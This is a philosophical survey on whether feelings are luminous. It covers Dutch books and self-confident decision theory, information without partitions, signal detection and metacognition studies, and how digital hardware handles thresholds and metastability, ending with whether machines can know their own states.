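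One might suspect that this matters only when the bookmaker can read Jane's mind. A further example shows that it doesn't. Suppose her credence in rain is either 0.6 or 0.4, and she is 50% sure of each. Whatever her credence is, she can buy either of two tickets for 25 cents each:

- Ticket 1 pays $1 if it rains and her credence in rain is 0.4.
- Ticket 2 pays $1 if it stays dry and her credence in rain is 0.6.

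If her credence is 0.6, she thinks ticket 1 has a 30% chance of winning (0.6 × 0.5) and ticket 2 a 20% chance. So she buys only ticket 1, which can't win, because her credence isn't 0.4. If her credence is 0.4, the percentages are reversed and she buys only ticket 2, which can't win either. She loses 25 cents in every case, and the bookmaker doesn't need to know anything about her credences.

Philosophers usually take a guaranteed loss of this kind, known as a Dutch book, as a sign that someone's credences don't fit together. Jane's credences do fit together, and no set of bets that she would accept at any single credence is certain to lose. She loses because her choice of ticket varies with her credence, and she can't tell what her credence is.

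### Self-confident decision theory

Isaacs and Levinstein respond by changing the decision rule and leaving the credences alone. A *self-confident* theory evaluates each option using the agent's credences conditional on their actual decision situation. If D is that situation, c the agent's credences and u their utilities, the theory recommends the option *a* with the highest value of

sum over all worlds w of c(w given D) × u(a, w).

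Given Jane's actual decision situation, her credence in rain is 1/2 with probability 1, so her second bet is worth −$1 and she should decline it. Bets on the rain itself are unaffected as long as the rain is independent of her decision situation.

She can also expect to profit from the two tickets if she follows the rule. If her credence is 0.6, ticket 1 is worthless given that fact, but ticket 2 wins whenever it stays dry, which has a probability of 0.4. She should buy ticket 2 for 25 cents, for an expected profit of 15 cents. If her credence is 0.4, she should buy ticket 1 by the same reasoning.

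None of this requires Jane to learn what her credence is. The theory already takes her credences as an input, so it can use the facts about what they are. The change is compatible with both main schools of decision theory. Causal decision theory evaluates options by what they would bring about, and evidential decision theory evaluates them by what choosing them would indicate.

One objection is that such agents couldn't exist. Some philosophers hold that credences are just a way of describing how someone would bet. On that view, a person who would bet on something at any odds is certain of it, so a self-confident Jane would already be certain of her credence. Isaacs and Levinstein reply that this assumes the standard theory, and they show how to derive credences from an agent's choices and comparisons of likelihood without assuming it. They add that their rule would still be useful to people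 who are mistaken about their options, since which options someone has doesn't depend on how we describe their bets.

### Whether anyone could use the rule

Many philosophers expect decision theory to guide action. Frank Jackson wrote that whatever guides someone's action must in some sense be present to their mind. Self-confident theories seem to violate this requirement badly. Isaacs and Levinstein admit that a self-confident agent would bet her life, in return for a nickel, that she is in exactly the decision situation she is in. She would win, but she would probably expect to die and have no idea why she had accepted the bet.

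Isaacs and Levinstein answer that standard theories already fail to provide this kind of guidance. If a woman has a high credence in rain but is very unsure what her credence is, then on the standard theory she should bet on rain at even odds because of a credence she can't identify. Srinivasan made a similar point about norms in general. Isaacs and Levinstein ask, "Why not be a somnambulist who takes winning bets?", since such an agent is a sleepwalker either way.

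But the two kinds of theory differ in how much harm a small mistake can do. Suppose Jane's credence in rain is 0.52 and she acts as if it were 0.50. If she bets on rain with $1 at stake, the mistake costs her at most 2 cents in expected value. If she bets her life that her credence is exactly 0.50, she dies. People who have to work out what a theory recommends can therefore follow the standard one fairly well if they know their credences roughly, but that may not be enough to follow the self-confident one.

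Isaacs and Levinstein can reply that by "following" a theory they mean only acting in line with it, for whatever reason. They imagine someone building a robot servant, Hal, who will always be somewhat unsure of his credences, utilities and options. The builder can still choose the function that turns these into actions, and a self-confident function would give Hal many of the benefits of self-knowledge even though he lacks it. This is a good argument about which function to build into Hal, but it doesn't give someone like Jane a way to become self-confident.

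Self-confident theories are sometimes easier to follow than standard ones. In an example from Andy Egan, Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He is fairly sure that he isn't one, but he thinks that only a psychopath would press it, and he would much rather live with psychopaths than die. Isaacs and Levinstein add that Paul doesn't know whether he really wants all psychopaths dead. Under standard causal decision theory, he should press if he wants them dead, so he can't work out whether he should. Under the self-confident version, he can reason by cases. If he wants them dead, then given that he does, he is probably a psychopath and shouldn't press. If he doesn't, he has no reason to press. Either way he shouldn't press, and he can know this without knowing what he wants. Isaacs and Levinstein chose the details to produce this result, but the example shows that their theories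 aren't always harder to follow.

Another worry is that if people should act as if they were certain of their credences, perhaps they should also act as if they were certain of their exact height, or of everything that is true. Isaacs and Levinstein answer that decision theory already takes credences, utilities and options as inputs, but not height. They would be happy to make an agent "height-confident" if someone could build one whose actions depended directly on its height.

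### When free information does harm

Isaacs and Levinstein stipulate that Jane is unsure of her credences. In fixed-margin models, this uncertainty doesn't have to be stipulated, because people can't tell apart some cases in which they should have different credences. These models also conflict with the idea that free information is never harmful.

Suppose a water gauge can show level 1, 2 or 3, each equally likely, and a player who glances at it can't tell neighbouring levels apart. A bet pays $1.20 if the gauge is at level 2 and loses $1 otherwise. Without looking, the player would expect to lose about 27 cents on average and would decline. If he looks, he bases his decision on whichever levels he can't rule out:

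| Actual level | Levels he can't rule out | Expected value of the bet | Decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 2 | +$0.10 | Takes it | Loses $1 |
| 2 | 1, 2 and 3 | −$0.27 | Declines | $0 |
| 3 | 2 and 3 | +$0.10 | Takes it | Loses $1 |

He bets only in cases where he loses. Looking at the gauge costs him about 67 cents on average, so he should be willing to pay up to that amount not to look.

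This contradicts the usual reading of a theorem that I. J. Good published in 1967. Good assumed that information divides the possibilities into separate *cells* and that the person learns which cell they are in. They can then pick the best option for each cell, which can't be worse on average than picking one option for all cells. The player's information doesn't form cells, because the levels he can't rule out at level 1 overlap with those he can't rule out at level 3. Both include level 2, and the possible win there makes the bet attractive at levels 1 and 3, but he doesn't bet when he is at level 2.

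Geanakoplos (2021), in *Game Theory Without Partitions, and Applications to Speculation and Consensus*, a paper that he first circulated in 1989, worked out exactly when information without cells is safe. Provided that the agent takes it at face value, it never does harm on average if it meets three conditions, and if it fails any of them there is some decision in which it does:

- The agent never rules out the truth.
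- Whoever knows something knows that they know it (the KK principle).
- The sets of possibilities that the agent can't rule out in any two situations are *nested*, meaning that either they don't overlap or one contains the other.

The player at the gauge never rules out the actual level, but his information fails the other two conditions. KK fails at levels 1 and 3, as it does in other fixed-margin models, and the sets {1, 2} and {2, 3} overlap without either containing the other.

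KK alone therefore doesn't guarantee that information is harmless. Suppose someone looks at two paintings, at most one of which is a fake. They can tell when a painting is genuine, but when it is a fake they can't rule out that it is genuine. KK holds here, but nesting fails. In numbers taken from one of Geanakoplos's examples, the probability is 3/7 that both are genuine and 2/7 for each painting that it is the fake. A bet wins $1 if both are genuine and loses $1 otherwise. The viewer should decline the bet before looking, but after looking they always accept it, because even when one painting is a fake they think the chance that both are genuine is 3 in 5. They lose about 14 cents on average.

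### Changing the evidence or changing the rule

Salow, in *The Externalist's Guide to Fishing for Compliments*, takes results like these as a reason to reject the models. He imagines wanting to believe that his colleagues like him, whether or not they do. A friend who knows the answer sets the hand of Williamson's unmarked clock to 53 minutes if they do, and tosses a coin to choose between 52 and 54 if they don't. Salow then looks at the clock, and can tell where the hand is only to within one minute. If it is at 53, he learns nothing. If it is at 52, he can rule out 54, and if it is at 54, he can rule out 52. So if he started out 50% confident that he is popular, his confidence stays at 50% when he is popular and rises to two-thirds when he isn't.

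One might reply that the agent needn't become more confident if he can't tell that his evidence has improved. Salow answers with a second set of instructions, under which the agent gets evidence of his popularity only if he is popular. By using both sets, the agent can know in advance that he will get some evidence of his popularity. Salow finds it absurd that anyone could reassure themselves like this. He also proves that, under some idealising assumptions, people can bias their inquiries in this way if and only if their evidence can fail to settle what their evidence is. He concludes that evidence always settles this, but concedes that some readers will reject that conclusion and accept that biased inquiry is possible.

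Dorst (2019), in *Evidence*, requires less. He holds that people can rationally be unsure what their evidence supports, but should always expect to do at least as well by following it as by settling on any particular option without it. This implies that whenever people should be sure of something, they should also be sure that they should be sure of it. If people should be sure of exactly what they are in a position to know, KK follows. Dorst concludes that philosophers who put knowledge at the centre of epistemology, as Williamson does, can't also reject KK. He also defends nesting, and would redescribe the example of the two paintings by separating cases by which genuine painting the viewer can recognise more securely.

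A follower of Williamson can instead accept that free information is sometimes harmful. This is less strange than it sounds if people's judgement is limited, but it is awkward to say that a player who responds perfectly to what he knows should pay not to look at a gauge.

Self-confident decision theory would prevent the harm without removing the margin for error. The player has different credences at each level, so conditioning on his actual credences singles out the actual level. He would decline at levels 1 and 3 and bet at level 2, for an average gain of 40 cents, although he still couldn't tell which level he was looking at.

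Both results depend on the player learning nothing from his own choice. Geanakoplos notes that an agent who knew his own plan and what he was about to choose would have further information. At level 1, a standard player who notices that he is about to bet can infer that the gauge isn't at level 2, where he would decline. He already knows that it isn't at 3, so he should decline the bet. A self-confident player who notices that he is about to bet can infer that the gauge is at level 2. People usually find it much easier to notice that they are about to accept a bet than to tell neighbouring levels apart on a gauge, so neither the loss nor the gain is likely to last unless the bet is final before the player notices.

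## Measuring how well people know their own states

In the examples so far, philosophers stipulated a margin of one minute on a clock, one level on a gauge, or 10 freezons of cold. To estimate the margin for actual people, we can turn to psychologists, who have spent more than a century measuring how well people judge their own perceptions. Their measurements leave little doubt that human judgement is noisy. It is much harder to tell whether any of the noise lies between a person's feeling and their judgement of it, as it must to threaten luminosity.

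### Signals, noise and criteria

Most of this research relies on *signal detection theory*, which engineers developed to evaluate radar and psychologists later adapted to perception. Suppose a warm probe touches someone's hand, and they have to say whether it is the hotter or the cooler of two probes. Each touch produces a signal in their nervous system, but random noise makes the signal from the same probe stronger on some touches than on others. The person answers "hotter" if the signal is above a cut-off called the *criterion*.

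The quantity d′ ("d-prime") is the distance between the average signals from the two probes, divided by the standard deviation of the noise. If the averages are 10 and 14 and the standard deviation is 2, d′ is 2. With the criterion halfway between the averages, at 12, the person identifies each probe correctly 84% of the time. If they lower the criterion to 10, they correctly identify the hotter probe 98% of the time but also call the cooler one "hotter" half the time. Their d′ is still 2, because they are more willing to say "hotter" but no better at telling the probes apart. The woman with the noisy switch faced the same trade-off when she chose her cut-off.

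In *Introspection Is Signal Detection*, Morales applies the theory to feelings, with the feeling taking the place of the probe. A pain produces an inner response, which also varies randomly, and the person judges that they are in pain if the response is above their criterion. A severe toothache produces a response so far above the criterion that mistakes are very rare. An hour after a strong painkiller, a faint ache may produce a response below the criterion, and the patient sincerely but wrongly says that the pain has gone. Another patient with the same ache, who knows that painkillers take several hours to work fully, sets a lower criterion and correctly says that they are still in pain.

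This would explain why people fail to recognise their feelings mainly when the feelings are faint, as Williamson's argument suggests. But Morales assumes that a feeling and the response to it can each occur without the other. Philosophers who think the two are constitutively connected deny this. Morales, like Johnson, thinks that a frightened dental patient can mistakenly believe they are in pain before the drill touches them. Someone who rejects his model could say that the fear caused a real, brief pain.

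### Confidence in one's own answers

Experimenters can't check a feeling directly, so most experiments ask about something they can check. Participants judge which of two stimuli is stronger, then rate their confidence in that answer. People who are more confident after right answers than after wrong ones have some *metacognitive sensitivity*. This is different from being confident in general. If a very modest person rated every answer as a guess, an experimenter couldn't tell from the ratings whether that person could distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones.

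Easy tasks make people look more self-aware than hard ones. Someone who performs at chance can't tell which of their answers are right, because the right ones are lucky guesses. Brian Maniscalco and Hakwan Lau designed a measure called meta-d′ to deal with this problem, which Fleming and Lau (2014) explain in *How to measure metacognition*. The measure compares the person with an ideal observer, whose confidence uses all the evidence behind its answers. Meta-d′ is the d′ that the ideal observer would need to produce confidence ratings as informative as the person's.

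The ratio meta-d′/d′ is 1 when a person's confidence reflects all the evidence behind their answers. Someone with a d′ of 2 and a meta-d′ of 1.6 has a ratio of 0.8, so about a fifth of that evidence is not reflected in their confidence.

Beck, Peña-Vivas and colleagues (2019), in *Metacognition across sensory modalities*, measured this ratio for sensations close to the ones that philosophers discuss. A probe touched the back of each participant's hand twice, once at 38°C and once at a higher temperature. The participant said which touch was warmer and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. In a painful version, the cooler touch was at 45°C and the question was which touch hurt more. A third task used the contrast of striped patterns on a screen. The computer adjusted the difficulty so that people would be right about 71% of the time. The averages for the 36 participants were:

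| Task | Correct answers | d′ | meta-d′/d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual contrast | 71.7% | 1.21 | 0.90 |
| Warmth | 68.9% | 1.08 | 1.00 |
| Heat pain | 72.2% | 1.23 | 0.88 |

Beck and colleagues did not find lower ratios for warmth and pain than for vision. They had expected lower ratios because the senses of warmth and pain protect the body and have less need for fine distinctions.

The ratio of 1.00 for warmth means that people's confidence reflected their chances of being right about as well as their evidence allowed. It does not mean that they knew exactly how warm each touch felt, since they chose the wrong touch 31% of the time, and some made mistakes even when the temperatures were five degrees apart. Someone can have a perfect ratio and still need a wide margin for error, like Goldstein and Waxman's ideal woman, whose confidence is exactly as low as it should be near the boundary.

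The ratio also depends on what counts as a right answer. In the pain task, the right answer was the hotter touch, so a participant who correctly reported that the cooler touch hurt more would have been marked wrong.

### Differences between people and the effects of training

In the same experiment, people with high ratios for vision tended to have high ratios for warmth too (a correlation of 0.42), but not for pain (−0.04). Brain damage can also affect the ratio. Morales cites a 2014 experiment by Fleming and others in which patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex performed a visual task normally, but their ratios were about half the usual size.

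It is risky to conclude from such results that a particular person has poor self-knowledge. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, compared 17 measures on six large datasets and found that none had every property researchers would want. The ratio depended only weakly on task difficulty, but a person's ratio on one day poorly predicted their ratio on another. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement between days, its reliability was 0.16 with 50 trials a day and only 0.42 with 400. The reliability of people's average confidence was above 0.86.

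People can improve with practice. Carpenter, Sherman and colleagues (2019), in *Domain-General Enhancements of Metacognitive Ability Through Adaptive Training*, gave 61 people eight online sessions of judging which of two images was brighter. One group earned points for matching their confidence to their accuracy, and the other for coping with harder images. The first group's confidence became more accurate, even in a memory test they had not practised. Their ratios and their general level of confidence also rose. Earlier attempts at training had produced mixed results.

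Researchers disagree about why confidence loses information. The ratio alone can't settle this, because it falls both when people's evidence becomes noisier and when their criterion for high confidence drifts. Some researchers think a separate, noisier system in the brain monitors decisions. Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude*, tested another explanation. They asked 319 people which of two squares contained more dots. In some conditions one answer was more likely in advance or earned three times as many points, so the best strategy was to give the other answer only when the evidence for it was strong. This requires the same fine judgement as deciding whether one is highly confident. These choices were about as noisy as the confidence ratings.

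Confidence may therefore be noisy because judging the strength of evidence is hard, whether or not people are judging themselves. If this is right, Williamson's defenders don't need to assume that people have an especially poor inner sense. The woman who asks whether she still feels cold also has to judge whether something that varies by degrees is above or below a cut-off, and she could find this hard for the same reason.

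### Rating the same heat many times

Pain ratings bear more directly on luminosity, because people report how something feels. For *Limitations in the Assessment of Pain Reporting Reliability* (2026), Milde, Brinskelle and colleagues had 55 healthy people rate 49 brief heat stimuli on a scale from 0 to 100, seven at each of seven temperatures between 43°C and 50°C.

The same person often gave quite different ratings to the same temperature. The standard deviation of one person's ratings averaged 18 points for temperatures from 46°C to 48°C, and somewhat less at the extremes. Going from 47°C to 48°C raised the average rating by only 9 points. If the ratings are roughly normally distributed, someone who rates one stimulus at each of those two temperatures will rate the cooler one higher about a third of the time.

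Some of this variation probably comes from changes in the pain itself. The experimenters regularly moved the heating device to fresh skin, and the next rating was on average 33 points higher than it would otherwise have been. Milde and colleagues suggest that the new patch of skin was temporarily more sensitive, in which case people were correctly reporting worse pain. When they left out the first two ratings after each move, temperature explained 81% of the variation in a typical person's ratings, up from 65% with all ratings included. Pain can also fade with repetition. In *Anti-nociceptive properties of cardiopulmonary baroreceptors in patients with chronic back pain*, eleven healthy volunteers gave lower and lower ratings over ten repeated pulses of heat.

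Noise can also arise after a person has recognised their pain. They may know exactly how it feels but be unsure whether to call it 46 or 52. The squares of independent standard deviations add up, so a total standard deviation of about 18 points could come from 15 points of change in the pain, 6 points of error in recognising it and 8 points of uncertainty about the scale. It could also come from 16 points of change in the pain and 8 points of uncertainty about the scale, with no error in recognising it. The ratings would look the same in both cases, though only the first would be a problem for luminosity.

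Confidence ratings don't solve this problem unless confidence is a good guide to experience. Morales accepts that the two differ in principle but thinks the difference matters little in practice, because ratings of confidence and ratings of a stimulus's visibility have given almost identical results. The title of a more recent article suggests that the two can differ in practice: *Confidence reports during perceptual decision making dissociate from changes in subjective experience*.

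Preferences raise a similar difficulty, since there is no outside fact about which of two snacks someone should prefer. *Computational characterization of metacognitive ability in subjective decision-making* treats confidence in such a choice as the person's estimate of how likely they would be to choose the same way again. Researchers can check that estimate, but being consistent isn't the same as knowing what one wants, because a person whose tastes change daily could know them perfectly each day.

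### Mistakes far from any boundary

Carpenter and colleagues could train people's confidence because they knew which answers were right, but nobody can tell the woman on the cold morning whether she was right that she felt cold. In *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection* (2008), Schwitzgebel suggests that people are so sure about their own experience because nobody ever proves them wrong. He argues that they make large and lasting mistakes about that experience, even when they reflect calmly and carefully.

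His best example is vision. Most people he asks say that at any one moment they clearly see a fairly wide area, perhaps a square foot of their desk. But the eye picks up fine detail only in an area about the size of a thumbnail at arm's length. If someone looks straight ahead and slowly moves a playing card in from the side, it has to come surprisingly close to the centre before they can identify it. These facts about eyesight don't by themselves show what visual experience is like. But when people practise attending to things they aren't looking at directly, most of them decide that their experience is much less clear than they had said. Even if their first answer was right and the later one is wrong, introspection has misled them.

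He also describes a 2002 seminar at which philosophers of mind spent a week discussing whether thinking has an experiential character of its own, beyond images and feelings. At the end, seventeen said it does and eight disagreed. Unless people's minds differ enormously, some of them were wrong about their own experience.

If Schwitzgebel is right, people's ignorance of their own experience extends far beyond Williamson's boundary cases. But most of Schwitzgebel's examples are about how to describe experience in general, and a defender of luminosity could accept them all and still hold that pain and feeling cold are luminous. Schwitzgebel allows that it is hard to be badly wrong about a vivid pain, but he objects that optimists about introspection rely too much on such cases, and points out that people confuse mild pains with itches and tingles. Unlike Williamson, he argues from examples instead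 of a general principle about knowledge.

Morales thinks that both optimists and sceptics overlook how much the accuracy of people's judgments about their experiences depends on the strength of those experiences. His model predicts, for instance, that people judge vivid mental images more accurately than faint ones, but he offers no measurements of this.

### From measured noise to a margin

Suppose an experiment did isolate people's errors in recognising their own pain, and the standard deviation was 6 points on the 100-point scale. The width of the margin would still depend on how reliable a belief has to be to count as knowledge, which the experiment couldn't determine. By the same calculation as for the noisy switch, a person would have to set their criterion about 14 points above the boundary of pain to keep the chance of a false belief under 1%, about 10 points above it for 5%, and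 about 5 points above it for 20%.

An experiment could count against the margin claim. Researchers could slowly warm a volunteer's hand while the volunteer keeps reporting whether it feels cold and how confident they are. If the volunteer's belief and confidence both switched from one extreme to the other within a tiny range, exactly where the cold feeling ended and in the same place every time, the volunteer would be like the creature for which Srinivasan grants that feeling cold is luminous.

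Skin temperature would not show precisely enough where the feeling of cold ended, because the volunteer's hand might feel cold at a given temperature on some occasions and not on others. Even if the volunteer reported the feeling correctly every time, their answers would appear to change gradually with temperature. The researchers would need another measure of the feeling, such as a pattern of brain activity that matches people's reports when they are clearly cold or clearly warm.

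A gradual change relative to that measure would be evidence that people misjudge their feelings near the boundary, though someone who believes in a constitutive connection could reply that the measure was wrong about the feeling. Mckilliam writes in *Detecting Introspective Errors in Consciousness Science* that many people think problems of this kind are difficult or even impossible to overcome. The reply would be less convincing if several independent measures, such as brain activity, reflexes and later choices, agreed with one another but not with what the volunteer said.

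## Machines that read their own memory exactly

People who are asked repeatedly whether their hand feels cold may change their answer even though the feeling has hardly changed. A computer program that tests whether a stored whole number is greater than 100 always gives the same answer for the same number, and its answer changes exactly between 100 and 101. If such a program can have beliefs, it looks like an exception to the claim that no nontrivial condition is luminous.

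Srinivasan's version of the argument does not cover every conceivable subject. Srinivasan applies it to subjects whose beliefs carry over from one situation to very similar ones. As a conditional, the argument's result is that a condition is not luminous for a subject if:

- there are two very similar cases, and the condition obtains in only one of them,
- a subject who believes in that case that it obtains would be at least disposed to believe it, or would be almost as confident of it, in the other, and
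- knowledge requires that the subject could not easily have made such a mistake.

Gradual change by itself guarantees only the first of these. Williamson, Berker and Srinivasan wrote about people, so applying the conditional to a program goes beyond their work.

### A program that tests one number

Suppose a counter in a computer's memory counts down from 200 to 0 by ones. After each step, a program subtracts the counter from 100. If the result is negative, the program writes a 1 in another part of memory, called the record. Otherwise it writes a 0. The result is −1 when the counter is at 101 and 0 when it is at 100, so the record changes from 1 to 0 between them. These results differ by only one unit, but most computers store −1 as a row of ones and 0 as a row of zeros, so the program only has to copy the first digit into the record.

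Someone who denies that the program knows at 101 that the counter is above 100 needs a very similar case in which the record is 1 but the counter is not above 100. The obvious candidate is the case where the counter is at 100, but there the program has no disposition to write a 1. Srinivasan adds that if someone has no disposition at all to believe the same thing in two situations, this is part of what makes the situations dissimilar. By that standard, 100 and 101 are not very similar for this program, although they are consecutive numbers. The argument from degrees of confidence also fails, because a record of 0 is not almost a record of 1.

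The condition that the counter is above 100 is luminous for the program in the sense that, whenever it holds, the program has a true record of it that could not easily have been false.

The program does this without a constitutive connection, since the counter and the record are separate parts of memory and either could exist without the other. It has something like an inner sense, which is exact because the counter can only take discrete values. Berker assumed that an inner sense would be as inexact as eyesight.

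The record is probably not a belief. The program may use it as a person uses a belief, for example to determine whether to open a valve, but people can also combine a belief with others and give it up when they find evidence against it. A turnstile that locks after the hundredth visitor keeps an equally reliable record, and few people would say it has beliefs. If the record isn't a belief, the condition is not luminous for the program, because knowledge requires belief. But this failure is trivial, since a stone's temperature fails to be luminous for the stone for the same reason.

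An agent that clearly has beliefs and also contains such a counter is the more interesting case. The comparison would be just as exact if its result fed into a richer system. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) mentions existing AI systems that estimate their own internal states, for example by modelling the uncertainty of their perception. It also agrees with the philosophers Kammerer and Frankish that machine introspection may differ substantially from human introspection.

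### How hardware keeps 0 and 1 apart

Computers usually represent each *bit*, a 0 or a 1, by a voltage, and voltages vary continuously. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *The Digital Abstraction* (2017) explain how engineers get exact results anyway, starting with a design that fails. In this design, a voltage between 0 and 1 volt represents the brightness of each point in a picture, and the signal passes through a chain of circuits that should copy it. Each circuit adds a tiny error that no later circuit can remove, because a slightly wrong voltage is also the right voltage for a slightly different picture. The errors add up and the picture blurs. The woman on the cold morning faces the same difficulty if she has to detect how cold she feels, because a slightly wrong reading of her feeling is the right reading of a slightly different feeling.

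Engineers use two thresholds, with a forbidden zone between them, to separate voltages that count as 0 from those that count as 1. With a single threshold, a circuit would have to measure a voltage more precisely the closer it was to the threshold. In one example in the notes, a circuit has to treat any input up to 1 volt as a 0 and any input of at least 3 volts as a 1. Between 1 and 3 volts, it may do anything.

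The limits for outputs are stricter. A circuit has to send a 0 at no more than 0.5 volts and a 1 at no less than 3.5 volts. This leaves a *noise margin* of half a volt on each side. If a 0 leaves one circuit at 0.5 volts and picks up 0.4 volts of noise, it arrives at 0.9 volts and still counts as a 0. The next circuit then sends out a fresh signal within the stricter limits, so the noise doesn't accumulate. To do this, the circuit has to amplify differences, so that inputs 2 volts apart produce outputs at least 3 volts apart.

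Noise margins resemble Williamson's margins for error, since both make reliability depend on some distance from a boundary. But someone who warms up slowly must pass through the cases near the boundary, whereas engineers make sure that a circuit never has to classify a voltage there.

Some disturbances are too large for a noise margin and turn a stored 0 into a 1. Engineers protect against these by storing extra information. In the simplest scheme, the computer keeps three copies of each bit and uses the majority value. If each copy has an independent one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong only about three times in a trillion. Real memory usually uses codes that need less space.

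### Circuits that hang between 0 and 1

Gradual change causes trouble again wherever a machine must turn a continuous input into a definite choice. In *Buridan's Principle*, the computer scientist Leslie Lamport (2012) argues that a decision between separate options cannot be guaranteed to finish within a fixed time if it depends on a continuous range of inputs. He named the problem after Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves halfway between two bales of hay because it has no reason to prefer either.

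The proof assumes only that the donkey's position after an hour depends continuously on where it started. If it starts at either bale, it is still there after an hour. As the starting point moves smoothly from the left bale to the right, the position after an hour can't jump from one bale to the other, so for some starting points the donkey is still in between. The same is true for any other length of time.

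Lamport argues that the common suggestion of giving the donkey a rule for when it can't decide, such as to go left, doesn't work, because the donkey would then have to decide whether it can decide, which raises the same problem. Random jolts don't help either, because they are as likely to push the donkey into indecision as out of it.

Lamport explains that digital computers normally avoid this problem because they read a stored bit only when its voltage is in one of the two permitted ranges, and never while it is changing. The problem comes back when a computer deals with something that doesn't follow its clock. A keyboard, for example, may set a flag to request attention just as the processor is checking the flag. The processor may then read 2.5 volts where 0 volts means "no" and 5 volts means "yes", and some of its circuits may treat this as a 0 and others as a 1. It would be fine if the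 processor detected the flag slightly later, but it has to settle on one answer. According to Lamport, engineers overlooked the problem for years because they didn't believe that their circuits could produce "1/2's", and some computers probably failed once or twice a week as a result.

Engineers call this suspended state *metastability*. Ginosar (2011), in *Metastability and Synchronizers*, compares it to a golf ball resting on top of a hump, where the slightest breeze will make it roll down one side or the other. In one of his examples, a circuit that stores a single bit enters this state two million times a second. It also leaves it very quickly, because the chance that it is still undecided after a time t is

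e^(−t/τ),

where τ is about 10 trillionths of a second for the circuit in the example. If the computer waits for one tick of a billion-per-second clock before using the answer, t is 100 times τ, and the average time between failures is about 4 × 10^29 years. At extreme temperatures and low voltages τ can be ten times longer. The same design may then fail within a minute or two, even with far fewer incoming signals, though a chain of four such circuits would last about 1,000 years.

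Lamport thinks that turning continuous input into separate categories is probably central to human perception too. Srinivasan grants luminosity for a creature whose confidence jumps exactly where its feeling of cold ends. If Lamport is right, his principle explains why it is hard to imagine a person like that. If feelings vary continuously and people form beliefs about them by a continuous process, then for any deadline, some feelings would leave a person still undecided. Berker suggested giving the woman longer at each step, but this would only shrink the range of such feelings, not eliminate it. Her task is also harder than the processor's, because the processor can give either answer near the boundary, while she has to give the right one.

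This does not prove that nobody's feelings are luminous. Lamport notes that no experiment of finite precision can establish continuity, and in practice engineers can conclude only that decisions will occasionally take much longer than expected.

### Errors, delays and summaries

Exact reading can fail even with a stored whole number. A stray disturbance might turn the record into a 1 while the counter is at 100. This threatens the program's knowledge at 101 only if such an accident is a close possibility. Srinivasan imagines Hanna, who was extremely unlikely to form a certain belief but forms it anyway, and doubts that Hanna is disposed to form it in similar situations. Likewise, a program that writes the wrong record once in a quadrillion tests does not seem disposed to make that error in similar situations.

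If such accidents counted as close, the program would know nothing about its counter at any value, because the record is as easy to corrupt when the counter is at 5 as when it is at 100. That would be general scepticism rather than a problem about boundaries. When an accident does happen, the program fails to recognise that its counter is above 100, much as a stroke might stop someone from recognising their pain. Luminosity is only interesting, for machines or people, if we set such malfunctions aside.

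Delays are a more serious problem. When the counter drops from 101 to 100, the record remains 1 until the program finishes its next test, perhaps a few billionths of a second later. Until then the record is false, although the situation is very similar to the one just before, when it was true. If other parts of the machine can use the record at any time, that brief error is enough to make it unsafe. Designers can prevent this by locking the record until the test is finished.

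The lock doesn't help if moments during the change also count as cases. The voltage of the counter's last bit falls continuously from the range for 1 to the range for 0, so the counter passes through an unbroken chain of physical states between 101 and 100. By the rule in the lecture notes, the bit still counts as a 1 at 3.1 volts, but the voltage will have fallen further before the program can test it. The counter is therefore above 100 for an instant when the program is in no position to record this. The instant is far shorter than the woman's millisecond, but it still counts against luminosity. A defender could reply that the counter holds no number while it is changing. If that reply fails, the condition is luminous for the program only when the memory has settled.

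Reading a number while it changes can also cause mistakes far from the boundary. Ginosar warns engineers not to transfer a changing number bit by bit between parts that follow different clocks, because some bits may arrive before others. In binary, 128 is 10000000 and 127 is 01111111, so all eight bits change when the counter moves between them. A part that receives a mixture of old and new bits could read any number from 0 to 255. If it reads 0, it will register that the counter is not above 100, although 127 and 128 both are. The danger is smaller at the boundary itself, because 101 and 100 differ only in their last bit.

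The part of the machine that reports on its state might instead receive only a summary. Suppose a monitor gets the counter's value rounded to the nearest ten. It receives 100 for every value from 95 to 104, so within that range it can't tell whether the counter is above 100. But it can always tell whether the counter is above 104, because it receives 110 or more in exactly those cases. A fixed-margin model has no cutoff like 104, because the range of values the subject can't rule out moves with the actual state.

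In this example the machine as a whole contains the exact number, but the monitor doesn't have it. Agolli (2026), in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, similarly distinguishes between the information a system contains, the information it uses to reach and keep its conclusions, and the information available when it assesses them. Agolli imagines an AI agent that examines some software and correctly concludes that it has a security flaw. A reviewer with an excellent record mistakenly warns that investigations of this kind usually go wrong, and the part of the agent that assesses its own reasoning accepts the warning. The agent may still keep its conclusion because another part responds to signs that the reasoning was sound. Agolli argues that keeping the conclusion can be competent, even though the agent judges its own belief unjustified. Training the two parts to agree would not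 necessarily improve the agent's self-knowledge, since the assessing part might learn to approve whatever the agent already believes.

Whether such a machine is in a position to know its own state depends on what it can do without being rebuilt. If its monitor can request the exact number, the machine is in a position to know, like a distracted person who only has to pay attention. If the monitor has no connection to the number, an engineer could find it out but the machine could not.

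### Whether merely possible subjects matter

Suppose someone builds an agent that clearly has beliefs and reads its own counter perfectly. Philosophers disagree about whether an agent so unlike us would count against Williamson.

Berker's argument against confidence safety relies on merely possible creatures. Williamson's defenders could respond by admitting that some possible creatures have luminous feelings but insisting that human beings can't be like them. Berker considers this fallback but has grave doubts about it. The defenders would first need a new, non-arbitrary criterion for which patterns of confidence are reliable enough for knowledge, and would then have to show that human beings always fail to meet it.

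Srinivasan thinks that defenders of luminosity who appeal to possible creatures misunderstand the debate. If Williamson's argument were about every possible subject, it would be very easy to refute, because creatures for whom feeling cold is luminous are trivially possible. She thinks we should care whether *we* are luminous, because our own theories of mind, knowledge and ethics may assume that we are. She admits that Williamson is not entirely explicit about the scope of his claim. He wrote only that his cases are "physically and psychologically feasible", which she takes to mean feasible for creatures like us.

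Berker and Srinivasan are partly answering different questions. A possible creature could refute confidence safety without showing that people always know when they feel cold. The program with the counter doesn't help Berker's case against confidence safety, because its record satisfies that principle. The program is closer to the abrupt creatures that Srinivasan already concedes.

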